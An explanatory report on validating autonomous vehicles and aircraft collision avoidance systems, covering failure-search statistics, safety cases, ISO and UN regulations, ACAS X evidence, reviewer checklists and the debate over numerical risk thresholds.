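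A directed search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure probability. If a tester does 1,000 runs of directed search and 500 runs on random draws from the disturbance model, and nothing fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3/500, or 0.6 percent. The 1,000 directed runs may be stronger evidence that the system is sound, but they don't lower that bound.

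## Using search results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The main claim might be that a driverless taxi kills people no more often than careful human drivers do on the same streets. Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones, give evidence for each, and argue that together they establish the main claim. Search results are more useful for some of these claims than for others.

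| Claim | What a failure search can add | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The car never enters a crosswalk while someone is on it | A counterexample, which refutes the claim | A proof |
| The engineers know the main hazards | New types of failure | Field data on how often unlisted hazards turn up |
| The new version is at least as safe as the old one | Cases in which only the new version fails | Failure rates for both versions |
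| Fatal crashes happen less than once in 10 million hours | Failures around which to build a proposal distribution | Random runs, reweighted estimates or field data |

When a search refutes a claim, the developer can repair the system, restrict its use or weaken the claim. Suppose a search finds that a self-driving car overlooks pedestrians when the sun is low. The developer could retrain the perception software or keep the cars off the road around sunrise and sunset. The developer could also change "never" to "rarely" in the claim, but would then need a failure rate to support it.

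### Standards for road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses failures of this kind in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), which covers hazards from a system that works as built but perceives or decides badly. The older ISO 26262 series covers electronics that malfunction. ISO began a working draft of a second edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026, so the 2022 text is still current.

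ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Unknown hazardous scenarios are in Area 3. A search that finds a new failure moves that scenario out of Area 3 but does not show how much risk remains there. Developers have to show that this remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists exploring real-world scenarios and long-term fleet testing among the recommended methods.

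Engineers can use fleet data to estimate how often new types of hazardous events will occur. Suppose a fleet records 400 hazardous events, and 20 of them are the only ones of their type. The Good–Turing formula estimates that 20/400, or 5 percent, of future hazardous events will be of types nobody has seen yet. The formula assumes that the events come from ordinary operation, so it doesn't work on failures found by a directed search.

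An annex to the standard gives an example for automatic emergency braking. The hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it. In the example, such braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance per collision. If that distance is one million kilometers, the 3/n bound requires three million kilometers of test driving without a false alarm.

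Field testing for fatal crashes requires impractically long driving distances, so Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of reducing them. They found shortcomings in all of them and concluded that none can fully replace field testing.

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) is a guide to scenario-based testing that applies only to limited-access highways. It recommends varying known hazardous scenarios to discover unknown ones, and has an annex on constrained random testing for the same purpose. The developer can state a test objective as a maximum rate of some dangerous behavior, or as a requirement to prevent every accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent.

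Under ISO 34502, a scenario is hazardous if harm occurs unless someone or something other than the automated system prevents it. A search that counts only collisions as failures would miss some hazardous runs, such as those where another driver swerves to avoid the automated car. The standard's main method analyzes road situations and general sensor limits, not the particular software, so that testers can reuse the scenarios on different systems. An adaptive search complements this method by looking for the weaknesses of one system.

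UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a test distance or an acceptable failure rate.

### Legal rules in late 2026

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, combines fixed scenarios with a general duty to look for more. One fixed scenario is another vehicle cutting in. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment, in seconds, is more than

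v/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2

where v is the speed difference in meters per second. The formula assumes braking at 6 meters per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At a difference of 60 kilometers per hour, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. A search program could use this rule to sort its collisions automatically. A crash after a cut-in at 2 seconds would violate the regulation, while one at 1 second might be unavoidable. (The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.)

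Manufacturers must also generate scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable critical situations and document how they did so. The regulation advises them not to limit the scenarios to values already recorded in databases, and failure search is well suited to following this advice. The regulation also requires evidence for the assumptions behind the chosen values.

A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is within this limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night.

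A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in this group decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the text.

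Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July. They have six months, until the end of January 2027, to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both texts require a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules set no single measure of performance, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes of the January draft.

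Whether a search that finds no failures supports a safety claim therefore depends largely on what evidence each authority accepts. A joint guidance document is supposed to make their decisions consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes it as a draft that still needed restructuring before a September meeting. Until the guidance is final, two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same search result.

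### The evidence for ACAS X

For ACAS X, the rates came from simulations of large sets of encounters, and the individual failures came from a different kind of test. A key measure from the simulations was the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. If 1,000 encounters in a set end in an NMAC without the system and 100 do with it, the ratio is 0.1. Developers also measured how often the system issued advisories, because pilots may stop trusting one that interrupts them needlessly.

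Stroeve describes how designers changed the system, reran the encounters and learned how each choice affected the results. Stress testing also found specific failures, which were used both to redesign the system and to support its certification. Lipkis and colleagues give the same two purposes for their tests of ACAS sXu, the drone version.

The weakness of this process is that simulations guided the design and then helped to judge it. Stroeve therefore argues that approval tests should use sufficiently independent methods. Simulator studies with real pilots help, but they cover far fewer encounters.

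Outsiders cannot check all of the design assumptions either. The published standard for the airliner version gives 362 algorithms in full but omits the probability model and the reward function that the developers used to compute the system's decision tables. An outside tester can still search the finished system as a black box.

### What a reviewer should demand

A report on a failure search can be accurate and still mislead by omission. A reviewer should ask for nine things.

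| The report should give | What its omission could hide |
|---|---|
| The exact requirement, and how many runs triggered it | Harms outside the requirement, and passes that tested nothing |
| Every input the search could vary, with its range | Failures that the ranges exclude |
| The disturbance model and the data behind it | Rare events with a modeled probability of zero, or linked events treated as independent |
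| A comparison of the simulator with real tests | Real failures that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| The search methods, their settings and their budgets | A search too short or too poorly suited to find much |
| Results of random runs | A search no better than chance, and the lack of any bound on the failure rate |
| The detection rate on planted faults, by size of fault | A search that finds only large faults |
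| Every failure found, including repaired and dismissed ones | Real failures dismissed as simulator errors or as unavoidable |
| The rule for stopping, set in advance | A lucky streak presented as the whole test |

Stroeve's simulations of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger unmanned aircraft, show why the requirement matters. When two such aircraft strictly follow the system's guidance for staying well clear, they can end up unable to pass each other. A report that defines failure as a near mid-air collision (NMAC) would count these runs as successes.

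The last two items protect against the same abuse. Suppose a system fails in 2 percent of random runs, and the developer restarts the count after each failure until 300 runs in a row pass. This takes about 21,000 runs on average and produces about 430 failures. If the report describes only the final 300 runs, the 3/n bound appears to show a failure rate of at most 1 percent, half the true rate. A list of all failures would expose the problem, and a fixed stopping rule would prevent it.

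Evidence that the simulator is valid is likely to be the hardest to supply, because real tests are slow. The reviewer should at least ask whether the developer repeated simulated passes as well as simulated failures in real tests.

### The dispute over numerical risk claims

A numerical threshold gives regulators a basis for approving or refusing a system. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that laws on AI require acceptable risk without quantifying it or providing a way to measure it. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The authority rather than the developer would decide how much risk the public should bear, and anyone could repeat the test against the same threshold.

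Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They also cite DO-178, the aviation software standard, and report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. This record supports their proposal less than it seems to. DO-178 controls how engineers develop and check software, so the record does not show that anyone measured a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing. The record also leaves out crashes in which software followed a dangerous specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software pushed the nose down, as designed, in response to a faulty sensor.

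The main objection to numerical claims is that a single figure doesn't show the assumptions behind it. Levy and Perl's test, for example, makes many small random changes to an input and each time records the neural network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates the chance that a score crosses the failure threshold.

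Suppose 99.9 percent of the scores follow a normal distribution and the rest follow one three times as wide. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one score from the wider distribution, so a check of the fit would usually find no problem. At five standard deviations, the fitted curve would give a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million, but the true probability would be about 5 in 100,000, roughly 150 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. They also cite a comparison on small ACAS Xu networks in which the method came within 1 percent of exact results. If that means one percentage point, the comparison is far too coarse to check probabilities this small.

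Comparing two systems is often more reliable than estimating the risk of either, because errors that affect both can partly cancel, though they don't always. In one such comparison, on the 75 million simulated encounters, TCAS had about 22 percent more near mid-air collisions than ACAS X.

Suppose that comparison added altimeter errors afterwards, and that simulating them would raise its estimates for turning aircraft by 63 percent for ACAS X and 5.6 percent for TCAS, as it did Stroeve's. If encounters with turning aircraft accounted for about 40 percent of each system's NMACs, the advantage of ACAS X would disappear. This calculation shows that a result based on tens of thousands of simulated NMACs can depend on one modeling choice. It is not evidence that ACAS X is worse, because Stroeve's percentages do not describe real traffic.

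Betschinske and colleagues find opposing errors in the limit from the emergency braking example. It is too strict because many false alarms cause no collision, and too lenient because the system cannot prevent every rear-end collision caused by humans. The resulting figure does not show which error is larger.

Even without a numerical threshold, deciding whether a car is as safe as a competent and careful driver means choosing how quickly that driver reacts and which scenarios count. Those choices are harder to challenge if nobody writes them down. Critics are right that a figure is misleading without its assumptions, but publishing the assumptions addresses this without abandoning thresholds.

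A developer should recalculate the failure probability under each plausible version of the main assumptions, such as slower pilots or longer gusts. If the probability stays below the threshold every time, the regulator can rely more on the result. If it exceeds the threshold under one version, the developer needs better data on that assumption.
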